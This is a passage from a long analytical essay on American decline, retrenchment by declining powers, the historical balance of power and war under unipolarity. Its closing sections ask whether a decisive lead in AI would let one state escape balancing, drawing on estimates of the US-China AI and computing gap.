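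Porter defends Kennedy by pointing out that his forecast was mild. Kennedy expected America's share of wealth and power to shrink slowly, and he advised its leaders to manage this sensibly. Porter thinks he was right about that. But a forecast that the leading country's lead will eventually shrink is almost as hard to refute as Waltz's prediction of a new balance of power. By 2002, according to Brookings, Kennedy was saying that there had never been such a "disparity of power" between one country and the rest. Phenomenal World (2026) reviews sixty years of failed predictions of American decline and asks whether the pessimists were "just early" or will always be wrong.

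American military spending has mostly fallen as a share of output, the opposite of what happens in the worked example. It fell to about 3 percent around 2000. After the attacks of September 2001 it rose, reaching almost 5 percent in 2010 according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Strategy of Retrenchment and Its Consequences* (2015). It has since returned to about 3 percent. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. That would be between 4 and 5 percent of output, a big increase but still a smaller share than when Kennedy published his book.

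Interest on the US federal debt overtook defence spending in the 2024 budget year, and in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected that it would rise from about 3.3 percent of output that year to 4.6 percent in 2036. Ferguson argued in 2025 that a great power that spends more on interest than on defence is unlikely to stay great for long. Habsburg Spain fits this rule, but Britain paid far more in interest than it spent on its army and navy for decades after 1815, and it was the world's leading power for most of that time.

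The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added to the American debt, but tax cuts, pensions, health care, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic added more. The debt may eventually force the United States to give up some commitments abroad, as Britain had to, even though those commitments did not cause most of it.

### Whether military spending slows growth

The most thorough attack on Kennedy's economics comes from Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth in *Don't Come Home, America*, a 2012 article in favour of keeping American alliances and bases. They first ask which causes of decline result from dominance. Robert Gilpin, whose theory of decline resembles Kennedy's, held that the cost of maintaining a leading state's position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. But most of the reasons he gave, such as slower growth in rich economies, a taste for consumption and a shift toward services,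 apply to any rich country, even one that isn't dominant, such as Sweden.

The one cause of decline that depends on dominance is the diversion of money from investment to defence, and Brooks and colleagues find virtually no evidence that it matters much. Economists have compared military spending with growth in many countries, using all the main models of growth, and have not found a consistent effect. Any relationship they do find is more often positive than negative. The political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson studied leading states over several centuries and did not find that a trade-off between consumption and investment explained their decline.

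If military spending slowed American economic growth, then America's allies Japan and West Germany, which spent much less, should have kept gaining on the United States. They were catching up in the 1980s, but they stopped once their incomes were close to American levels, even though the gap in military spending kept widening. Ordinary theories of growth predict this pattern, since poorer countries can copy technology that richer ones have to invent.

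A positive relationship between military spending and growth may only mean that governments buy more weapons when the economy is doing well. The evidence has also shifted somewhat since 2012. J. Paul Dunne, an economist whose earlier review Brooks and colleagues quote, surveyed almost 170 studies with Nan Tian in 2013 and found stronger signs that military spending slows growth, especially in data from after the Cold War. Brooks and colleagues accept that Soviet levels of spending, kept up for decades, would do real harm. At the American level of 3 to 5 percent of output, any harm is apparently small enough that economists still disagree about whether it exists.

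The possible savings are also fairly small. Two analysts at the libertarian Cato Institute estimated in 2011 that the United States could save about $900 billion over ten years by ending every alliance, bringing all its troops home and shrinking its forces to match. That is about $90 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of output. The saving would be worth having, but it would not decide whether the United States remained a great power.

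None of this rules out overstretch, because costs could still outpace the economy without slowing it. Brooks and colleagues reply that in every case of overextension in Kennedy's book, the main cause was resistance from other great powers, and they argue that the United States faced nothing comparable. In 2012 they did not expect China's rise to require a dramatic increase in American military effort any time soon. That looks less certain now that an American president has asked for such an increase. But their general point is good, and it applies even more strongly to a state with truly unbalanced power, because no rival can force it to spend more to stay ahead.

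### What declining powers have done

A sensible government would cut its commitments before it ran out of money, a policy scholars call retrenchment. Gilpin doubted that many governments do this. He thought that interest groups block reform at home and that concessions abroad make the state look weak, so leaders forced to choose between decline and war have usually chosen war. If he is right, the end of a state's dominance could be very dangerous for everyone else.

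In *Graceful Decline?*, the political scientists MacDonald and Parent (2011) tested this view on 18 cases of what they call acute relative decline since 1870. They ranked the great powers by share of economic output and counted a case whenever one fell in rank and stayed down for at least five years. By their count, the declining state retrenched in 11 to 15 of the cases (61 to 83 percent). War broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four cases.

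*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, reports that over five years declining powers cut their military personnel by an average of 0.8 percent, while other great powers added 2.1 percent. Declining powers were also about a quarter less likely to start or join a military dispute. Those that fell furthest signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. Military spending still rose by 2.2 percent in the declining states, compared with 8.4 percent in the others, so retrenchment often meant growing more slowly than rivals rather than shrinking.

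Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench. If so, a state that is benign in the institutional sense has no particular advantage or handicap in retrenching, although one might expect voters and lobbies to resist cuts. The British cases fit this well. According to Ma (2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese review of the book that grew out of the article, MacDonald and Parent found that Britain's two main parties understood the country's decline in almost the same way and followed much the same policies in office.

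### Six recoveries

MacDonald and Parent conclude that retrenchment works. In their study, six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, while none of the three that did not retrench did.

With so few cases, this could easily be luck. Suppose that retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the 18 states. The other 12 states did not recover, so the chance that all three non-retrenchers would be among those 12 is

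12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16 ≈ 0.27

A result this good would therefore occur 27 percent of the time even if retrenchment had no effect. That figure depends heavily on the four states that may or may not have retrenched. If they did not, and none of them was among the six that recovered, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent, and the result would be much stronger evidence that retrenchment helps.

Even that figure would treat the cases as independent, but the same few countries keep reappearing and overtaking one another. A state can also regain its rank because a rival suffers a disaster, such as losing a war, which is little evidence that the state's own policy worked. States with milder problems may also find it easier both to cut back and to recover.

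### From eighteen cases to sixteen

*Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012) contains a debate over these findings, printed in the journal that had published them. Kyle Haynes objected to using economic output as the only measure of decline. MacDonald and Parent answered that output is objective, that no other index works equally well for every country and period, and that their critics accepted the basic argument anyway. The historian Philip Zelikow, who has worked in five American administrations, describes this exchange in his review *Decline or Renewal?* (2019) and sides with Haynes on the measure.

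Zelikow's examples are hard to dismiss. *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, revised the list to 16 cases but still included no American decline, not even after the Vietnam War, and no Chinese one. Yet tens of millions of people starved in China between 1958 and 1962. During those years and soon afterwards, its government broke with the Soviet Union, attacked India and threatened to fight the United States if American troops entered North Vietnam. The list also omits Germany before 1914. Russia's recovery from defeat and revolution in 1905 frightened German leaders, and Zelikow thinks this fear helped turn the July 1914 crisis into a war. He would have preferred a list of occasions when leaders believed their country was declining, since people act on what they believe. Such a list would depend heavily on the historian's judgement, but he expects it would also contain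 many examples of sensible retrenchment.

In the revised list, 13 states retrenched, two kept their existing policies and one expanded, according to The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019). In the book, MacDonald and Parent called a decline shallow if the state's share of great-power output fell by less than 2 percentage points over five years, and deep if it fell by more than 4. They expected states in shallow decline to economize mainly at home, and states in deep decline to give up commitments abroad as well.

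In their case studies, Britain retrenched before the First World War by bringing warships home from distant stations, allying with Japan and leaving the Caribbean largely to the United States. "We cannot have everything or be strong everywhere," wrote Admiral Sir John Fisher, who ran the navy. The two deepest declines they studied went worse. Russia did not reform enough at home after 1903, and France could not find allies strong enough to contain Germany after 1925. Ma also points to two awkward cases, Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987, when declining powers behaved quite belligerently. The Soviet case is the odder of the two because by the end of 1989 the country had left Afghanistan and let eastern Europe go, one of the largest retrenchments in modern history.

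Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 cases and Germany the rising one in eight (Defense One, *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, 2018), so the list may show mostly that the British were good at retrenching. Guzmán Castro, a Uruguayan scholar, notes in *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?* that Britain pulled back from the Americas largely to concentrate its forces against Germany. What was retrenchment from an American point of view therefore meant that Germany faced more British battleships.

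Castro also objects that if states adjusted to their means as readily as MacDonald and Parent believe, overextension would hardly ever happen, yet history has many examples of it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Wilhelmine Germany and imperial Japan were rising when they overreached, and MacDonald and Parent study declining states. Great powers may well be reckless while they are rising and become careful after another state has overtaken them.

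### States that nobody overtakes

MacDonald and Parent chose only states that had been overtaken, and they think being overtaken made those governments prudent. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, they write that great powers retrench because "the rigors of great power politics compel them to do so". A state that refuses to adjust loses out to rivals who notice its weakness. Their evidence therefore covers only states under an outside check, so we cannot infer from it whether a state would cut back if no rival were gaining on it.

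Losing first place may also be different from losing fourth. MacDonald and Parent acknowledged in 2011 that only one of their 18 cases involved a hegemon, in the loose sense of a leading power. Castro thinks it absurd to draw lessons about American decline from West Germany in 1967, which could rely on a stronger ally as the strongest state cannot. MacDonald and Parent's own theory also gives some reason for concern. As Ma explains it, they expect leading states to hide their decline and delay retrenchment, partly because everyone, including those states' own officials, is used to thinking of them as strong. Their chapter on Britain in 1872, when it still led the world, is titled "A Hegemon Temporizes".

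Haynes argued that declining states retrench earlier in regions where a friendly successor can keep order. In *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent called this theory real progress, despite some doubts about the details. Britain could leave the Western Hemisphere to such a successor, the United States. A state with unbalanced power might have capable allies in some regions, but strengthening them enough to take over would also create the outside check it lacks.

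Parent and MacDonald (2011) write in a magazine article, *The Wisdom of Retrenchment*, that American ambitions "spilled over their former limits" after the Cold War, once no other superpower restrained them. Their account suggests that discipline weakens when rivals disappear. Zelikow similarly thinks success is often more dangerous than decline. The United States tried gradual escalation in Vietnam after it had seemed to work in the Cuban missile crisis, and it invaded Iraq after what looked like an easy victory in Afghanistan.

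Kennedy's evidence that overstretch ruins states and MacDonald and Parent's evidence that states retrench prudently share a limitation, since both come from states that had strong rivals. Rivals made it expensive for Spain to keep fighting and gave Britain a reason to cut back. A state without strong rivals would be in less danger of bankrupting itself, but that is bad for other countries, because a dominant power that can pay for its mistakes has less reason to stop making them. The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, and in Iraq for more than eight of them, without spending as large a share of its output on defence as it had in 1987.

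## The historical record of balancing and war around a dominant state

If a dominant state has little reason to restrain itself, other countries need a way to restrain it. Waltz expected them to arm or form alliances until they had restored a balance of power, and he believed states had done this in every century we know about. His evidence came mostly from Europe after 1500, where coalitions defeated one would-be conqueror after another.

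### Balancing outside modern Europe

Nine scholars, including Deudney, tested Waltz's claim on other places and periods. The results are in an article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues' *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), and a book of eight case studies, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). The cases cover the Middle East in the time of Assyria; Greece and Persia; the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome; ancient India; ancient China; the Americas from 1400 to 1800; and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

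The researchers counted a state as dominant if it had political and military control over most of the system, since even Rome had neighbours it never controlled. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to stop another state that might come to dominate all the others. A king who sided with that state against a local enemy, even for good reasons, did not count as balancing because he was helping it.

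One state usually came to dominate the others. Assyria, Rome, Magadha in India, Qin in China and the Incas in the Andes each conquered most of their rivals, and China later dominated East Asia. The main exception is Greece, where about thirty cities defeated a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC. But many other Greek cities submitted to Persia or fought on its side, and by 338 BC Macedon dominated nearly all the Greek cities.

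Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why balancing fails. A coalition protects states that stay out of it as well as those that join, so each state is tempted to leave the fighting to others. States often struggle to tell which rising power is the main danger. Reforms that would help a weaker state compete usually threaten nobles or officials who can block them. Resistance to one dominant power can also help a worse one, as when the people of Tlaxcala helped Spain destroy the Aztec empire.

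Europe may have escaped domination by a single state partly because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining from its edges. A state that dominated the whole world would face no such newcomers.

These cases probably make dominance look somewhat more common than it was, since empires leave more records than quarrelling tribes do. But Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and also concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. He distinguishes theories about how states balance from theories about whether power ends up balanced, since states can try to balance and still lose. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) examines three ancient systems, each with three leading powers, and finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But all three systems ended in conquest.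 Rome absorbed the Greek kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean, one dynasty reunited China in 280, and another reunited it in 589.

Weaker states did not always suffer under a dominant one. Ming China let Korea govern itself in return for tribute and deference, and sent armies to help when Japan invaded in 1592. But Ming China also annexed Vietnam in 1407 and occupied it for twenty years, until the Vietnamese drove its soldiers out.

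### How Qin beat six rivals

In 656 BC, several northern Chinese states combined against Chu. For more than three centuries afterward, one state after another tried to dominate the rest and failed, much as later happened in early modern Europe. Hui explains how Qin eventually succeeded in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004).

Qin was a fairly weak western state that had recently lost land to its neighbour Wei. From 356 BC it reorganized for war. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription. Victorious soldiers received land and honours, and deserters faced torture or death. Wei had tried similar reforms earlier, but Qin carried them further.

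Before these reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power (7 percent). Afterwards it started 51 of 95 (54 percent) and won 47 of those 51. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing enough damage to stop its rise. Its six rivals also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars.

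Qin was good at dividing its enemies. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about a third of a mile) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin gave him only 6 li. Furious, he attacked Qin twice, lost both times, and had to give up 600 li of his own territory. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

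It made sense for the other states to worry about Qi first, because for decades it was stronger than Qin. In 284 BC a coalition crushed Qi. Qin was then plainly the main danger, but most of the others were already too weak to resist. Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BC.

Hui does not think this outcome was unique to China. She argues that would-be conquerors can overcome resistance if they strengthen their own governments and divide their opponents. Rulers who rely on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices, as many European kings did, weaken themselves and make it harder to conquer others.

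Qin was not a benign state, yet its rivals failed to unite against it even as it openly took their land. A state that had behaved well for decades would give its rivals much less warning, and they might have even more trouble agreeing that it was a threat.

### Armies and navies

In "Balancing on Land and at Sea" (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson compared great-power coalitions against the strongest land power in Europe with those against the strongest sea power in the world, over about five centuries. They found that the great powers often combined against a dominant land power but seldom against a dominant sea power. The great powers were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and they formed fewer and smaller coalitions against it as its lead grew.

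Levy and Thompson explain this by noting that an army can invade a neighboring country and annex a province, but a navy cannot occupy an inland city such as Vienna. Sea powers also tend to want access to markets more than the territory of other great powers.

No lasting coalition formed against Britain at the height of its naval power in the nineteenth century, which is evidence against Burke's prediction that other nations would combine against a Britain that controlled the world's trade. But Burke had lived through an exception during the American War of Independence, when Britain was at war with France, Spain and the Dutch Republic at the same time, and Russia organized neutral countries to protect their shipping from the British navy.

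The leading sea powers after Portugal were the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States, and each had some form of representative government. The leading land powers were mostly monarchies or dictatorships. Other great powers may therefore have tolerated the sea powers because of their institutions rather than their geography, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations. Levy and Thompson also counted only coalitions of great powers, which leaves out weaker states. In India, for example, Britain sought territory as well as markets, and local rulers lost their thrones to the East India Company.

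### Why so few states balanced the United States

The United States after 1991 was mainly a sea power in this sense, so the lack of a great coalition against it fits the pattern. William Wohlforth offered a simpler explanation in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999), which Monteiro summarizes. The American lead was so large, in every kind of power, that trying to offset it would have been too burdensome, and siding with Washington was easier. Wohlforth also pointed out that the states best placed to challenge the United States lived close together in Europe and Asia, so any that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours long before it worried the Americans.

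If Wohlforth is right, the absence of balancing is no evidence that other states thought the United States was benign. They might have been terrified and done nothing because balancing was hopeless.

In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) thinks American conduct mattered a great deal. He uses his theory that states balance against threats, rather than against power alone, to explain why the United States, the stronger superpower during the Cold War, also had the larger and stronger alliance. The Soviet Union was close to many of the countries that had to choose sides, and it had a large army designed for taking territory.

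In Walt's account, American allies stayed put after 1991 partly out of habit, partly because American protection was a good deal, and partly because Washington directed its most harmful actions at other countries. Russia, China, North Korea and Iran had more to fear from the United States and did more to resist it. This difference is good evidence for Walt, because Wohlforth's explanation alone doesn't show why Iran resisted more than Germany, which was much richer.

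Robert Pape argued in "Soft Balancing against the United States" (2005) that even friendly states had begun to resist the United States, though not by military means. By soft balancing he meant using diplomacy, international institutions and economic pressure to delay or frustrate a powerful state's military plans. His main example was the resistance of France, Germany, Russia and Turkey to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Pape thought the United States had lost its reputation for benign intentions because of President Bush's doctrine of preventive war.

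Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected, in a passage quoted by Kaufman and colleagues, that soft balancing is "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". Allies also argued with Washington during the Cold War, and nobody called that balancing. The opposition in 2003 did cost the United States money. Other countries had paid for most of the 1991 war against Iraq, but the United States had to pay for most of the second war itself. It still invaded, which suggests that soft balancing is a rather weak outside check on a state determined to act.

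### Whether China is balancing

China is the only country that could offset American power by itself. In a 2015 H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his book on unipolarity, Monteiro argued that China had chosen not to. Its economy was bigger, relative to the American one, than the Soviet economy had ever been, but it could not fight a long war outside its own region. He noted that its defence spending had stayed at about 2 percent of output for decades, which means that spending had grown only about as fast as the economy.

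The political scientist Michael Beckley answered that the defence budget had still grown by 170 percent in ten years, because the economy had grown rapidly while defence's share of it held steady. He added that the United States spent only about 1 percent of its output on defence while it pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century.

Some of what China has done since then is harder to explain by growth alone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it had about 320 nuclear warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) calls China an economic and military peer of the United States. But according to Foreign Policy's *China Faces Trump's Radical Use of Power* (2026), officials in Beijing still see the American military as supreme. Both could be right, because China is much stronger near its own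 coast than in Venezuela or the Persian Gulf.

A stronger China does not necessarily make its neighbours safer from the United States. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt expects a Chinese attempt to dominate Asia to fail because other Asian states would balance against it with American help. Japan and the Philippines, for instance, have territorial disputes with China but none with the United States. China, the country most able to check American power, therefore gives some of America's allies a reason to tolerate more from Washington.

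### Allies in 2025 and 2026

Events since January 2025 offer a rough test of Wohlforth's explanation against Walt's, because American power has changed much less than American behaviour toward allies. President Trump threatened Denmark and Canada and used tariffs to extract concessions from friendly governments. Allies should have behaved much as before if states respond only to power, but begun to resist if states respond to threats.

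At first, most foreign leaders tried to flatter Trump. Their gifts included golden crowns and luxury jets, and some nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Walt said the flattery did not really surprise him, because countries suffer when they resist the United States, and the many it had offended would find it hard to act together.

By January 2026 Walt thought allies were starting to pull away from the United States. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at Davos that countries in between the great powers could compete for favour or combine. He had just announced a new partnership with China in Beijing. *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) reports that Denmark's annual intelligence assessment listed American economic pressure among its concerns.

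America's allies in Asia have been more cautious. A University of Maryland analysis finds that Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines have strengthened their ties to the United States while also developing alternatives. Scholars call this hedging, and it makes sense for a country unsure whether its protector will defend it.

These reactions partly support Walt, since a nearly constant American lead cannot explain why Canada changed course. But distancing falls far short of a military coalition, and the year of flattery is what Wohlforth's theory predicts. European rearmament is also ambiguous. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, partly because they feared Russia and partly because Trump insisted. If they do, they will also depend less on the United States, whether or not they intend to.

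Canada and Denmark had reasonably relied on American goodwill for generations. They began seriously looking for alternatives only after that goodwill had become doubtful, which was late to start because an army takes years to build.

### Why weak states fight the strongest one

A dominant state can avoid a hostile coalition and still fight many wars. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro counted the interstate wars of the great powers since 1816. He treated the United States and the Soviet Union as the only great powers from 1946 to 1989, and the United States as the only one after that. He counted one "great-power year" for each year that each state was a great power.

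| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two great powers | 1990–2011, one great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Such wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The years after 1989 made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's years at war.

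The last row of the table, which Monteiro does not calculate, gives a different impression. A new war involving a great power began about once every four years before 1945 and about once every five and a half years after the Cold War. The one remaining great power fought unusually often, but there were no others to add to the total. By these figures, a single dominant state looks slightly safer for weaker countries as a group than the old multipolar system, and clearly more dangerous than the Cold War.

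Monteiro argues that these wars do not depend on the dominant state being aggressive. He describes three strategies it could follow. With defensive dominance, it tries to preserve borders, alliances and the distribution of power. With offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of these in its own favour. With disengagement, it leaves other regions alone. He describes American policy as mostly defensive in the 1990s, and as offensive in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005.

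Most weak states will go along with any of these strategies. But a dominant state usually has allies in each region, and those allies have local enemies. During the Cold War, these enemies could turn to the other superpower for protection. After 1991 there was no other superpower. Following Iraq's defeat that year, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

A government without a protector has to defend itself, and the best way is to build nuclear weapons. Once it has them, the dominant state can hardly threaten to overthrow it, so the dominant state has a strong reason to attack before they are finished. The weak government may expect this and build them anyway. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the dominant state will eventually overthrow him if he stays unarmed, but only a 25 percent chance that it will overthrow him before he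 finishes a bomb if he tries to build one. If the bomb would then make him safe, he is better off trying. The dominant state could change his mind by promising to leave him alone, but only if he believed that its future leaders would keep the promise.

Two later cases help explain why such rulers are hard to reassure. Eight years after Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes, NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. About two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons, and nobody has invaded it.

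War can also begin because a weak state misjudges what the dominant one will tolerate. Monteiro thinks Saddam Hussein did this when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that Serbia's leaders did it over Kosovo in 1999. In both cases the United States was defending the existing order, or at least thought it was. A dominant state with no wish to conquer anyone could still end up fighting wars like these.

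In Monteiro's theory, disengagement would keep the dominant state out of such wars, but only if it withdrew from every other region. If it kept bases and allies in one region, weak governments elsewhere would still have reason to fear it. Other countries would also be freer to fight one another. Monteiro could not test this part of the theory.

Beckley doubts that any of this is unique to unipolarity. In the H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, he pointed out that both superpowers fought weak states during the Cold War, and that their rivalry gave them reasons to care about places they would otherwise have ignored. He also said that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Syria is probably an exception, since it was secretly building a reactor when Israel bombed the site in 2007, but one case does not amount to widespread proliferation.

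### Four wars and one country

Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his claim that unipolarity is not peaceful. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By almost any other measure, he replied, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. The great powers were not fighting one another, and a person's chance of dying in a war was unusually low.

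The count of war years mostly supports him. The wars over Kuwait and Kosovo account for one year each, and the war in Afghanistan covers the other eleven, from 2001 to 2011. As Wohlforth says, Afghanistan is also the war that fits Monteiro's theory least well. The United States invaded because the Taliban were sheltering the people who had organized the attacks of September 2001, not because they were building a bomb or testing American patience over a border. Well over 90 percent of the cost and casualties of American wars since 1990 came from the long fights against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, which a theory about relations between governments does not easily explain.

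Wohlforth's evidence is now dated, however. In 2022 more people died in organized violence than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Those deaths could be blamed on the end of unipolarity if it had ended by then, but if the United States was still dominant, its dominance did not prevent them.

The absence of war between great powers predates unipolarity. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years, probably in large part because of nuclear weapons. American dominance may have helped keep the peace after 1991, for example by reassuring Germany and Japan that they did not need large armies, but we cannot tell from the historical record how much it helped.

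It is also hard to be sure that dominance made the United States more warlike. It fought two wars large enough for Monteiro's count during the Cold War, in Korea and Vietnam, and four in the next 22 years. If the risk had been constant and the six wars had fallen at random across the 66 years, the chance of at least four falling in the last 22 would be about 10 percent. This suggests that dominance raised the risk, but the calculation treats the wars as independent, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq grew partly out of the unresolved conflict of 1991.

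The United States fought four wars in 22 years despite having elections, courts and a free press, which counts against the claim that these institutions keep a dominant democracy out of most wars. One country's record is not enough to show that another democracy would have done the same, or that the United States would have done so without the attacks of 2001.

Wohlforth thinks unipolarity made these wars possible but not necessary, so a dominant state could learn restraint. After Korea and Vietnam, Washington came to prefer covert operations and proxy wars, and in 2012 he hoped that Iraq might have a similar effect. So far Americans seem to have learned to avoid long occupations more than the use of force. By January 2026, Foreign Policy reports, the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and sent special forces to remove the president of Venezuela. Neither country had nuclear weapons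 or an ally willing to fight for it.

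## Whether a decisive AI lead would make a state impossible to balance

Even at the height of its power, the United States never invaded a country that had nuclear weapons. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think a big enough lead in AI would remove this limit. They usually mean a lead in superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost every kind of mental work. If only one government had such AI, it could use the technology to design weapons, run factories and develop still better AI. If they are right, that government would cross the line Monteiro drew between unipolarity and hegemony, and other states could no longer choose whether to resist it.

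A lead is decisive only if every way of offsetting it fails. A rival might catch up through its own research, copy or steal the leader's work, join forces with other countries, threaten nuclear retaliation, or wreck the leader's project before it is complete.

### Months and multiples

People usually describe a lead in AI as a length of time. If one country is six months ahead, its best model can do today what the other country's best model will do in six months. How much that matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. Half a year's growth is the square root of a full year's, so a six-month lead makes the leader's best model about 3 times as capable if capability grows tenfold a year, and about 32 times as capable if it grows a thousandfold.

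When AI progress speeds up, a rival can fall further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of model capability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. A seven-month lag amounts to about 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. Eight points is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is noticeable but very unlikely to decide a war.

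If AI speeds up its own development, the gap could grow much more quickly. Suppose the leader takes twelve months to double its capability, then six months to double it again, then three, and so on. A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. When it completes its fifth, about eleven months later, it is nearly nine times as capable.

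*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, released in December 2025, predicts that the country with the best AI will keep pulling ahead until nobody can resist it, because once AI does most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. The forecast assumes that countries do not agree to limit dangerous AI, and that access to AI matters far more than anything else in deciding which of them prevails. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In that case the leader would slow down first, and its rival, which can often see which ideas worked, would narrow the gap. The forecast also becomes much less certain if progress levels off before AI can automate the research.

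### How far ahead the United States is

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one set of website-building tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

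Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On another 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. Hacking matters more in a conflict than web design does, so the American lead in militarily useful abilities may be wider than it appears from the headlines.

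*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the overall U.S. lead at around six months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October, but such a percentage is hard to convert into months or military strength. Most of these comparisons cover released models. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too.

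The American advantage in computing power is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

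It is unclear how much an advantage in computing power is worth. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published after its staff interviewed senior figures in national security, leaves open whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. China's record suggests that the benefit is less than proportional, since its models are only months behind American ones with about a seventh of the computing power. But Chinese developers may have managed this partly by copying, and more computing power also lets a country run more instances of whatever model it has.

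Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that either the United States or China will win the AI race outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he describes separate contests over the best models, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. He thinks the United States may stay ahead in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models abroad and puts AI into its factories. Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build AI with general human abilities. Kahl's argument is persuasive as long as an advantage in one contest does not decide the others. AI that could do research by itself might well decide them, since its owner could use it to improve robots and factories too.

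### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI already helps people develop better AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all of this research by itself. They imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

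If AI were already having an effect like this, the highest score on Epoch AI's index should be accelerating, but it has risen in a straight line since September 2024. This is weak evidence, because a point near the top of the scale may represent a bigger advance than one lower down. Advances may also be getting harder to find, so that a lab needs more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. That help would not let the lab pull far ahead of rivals that also use AI.

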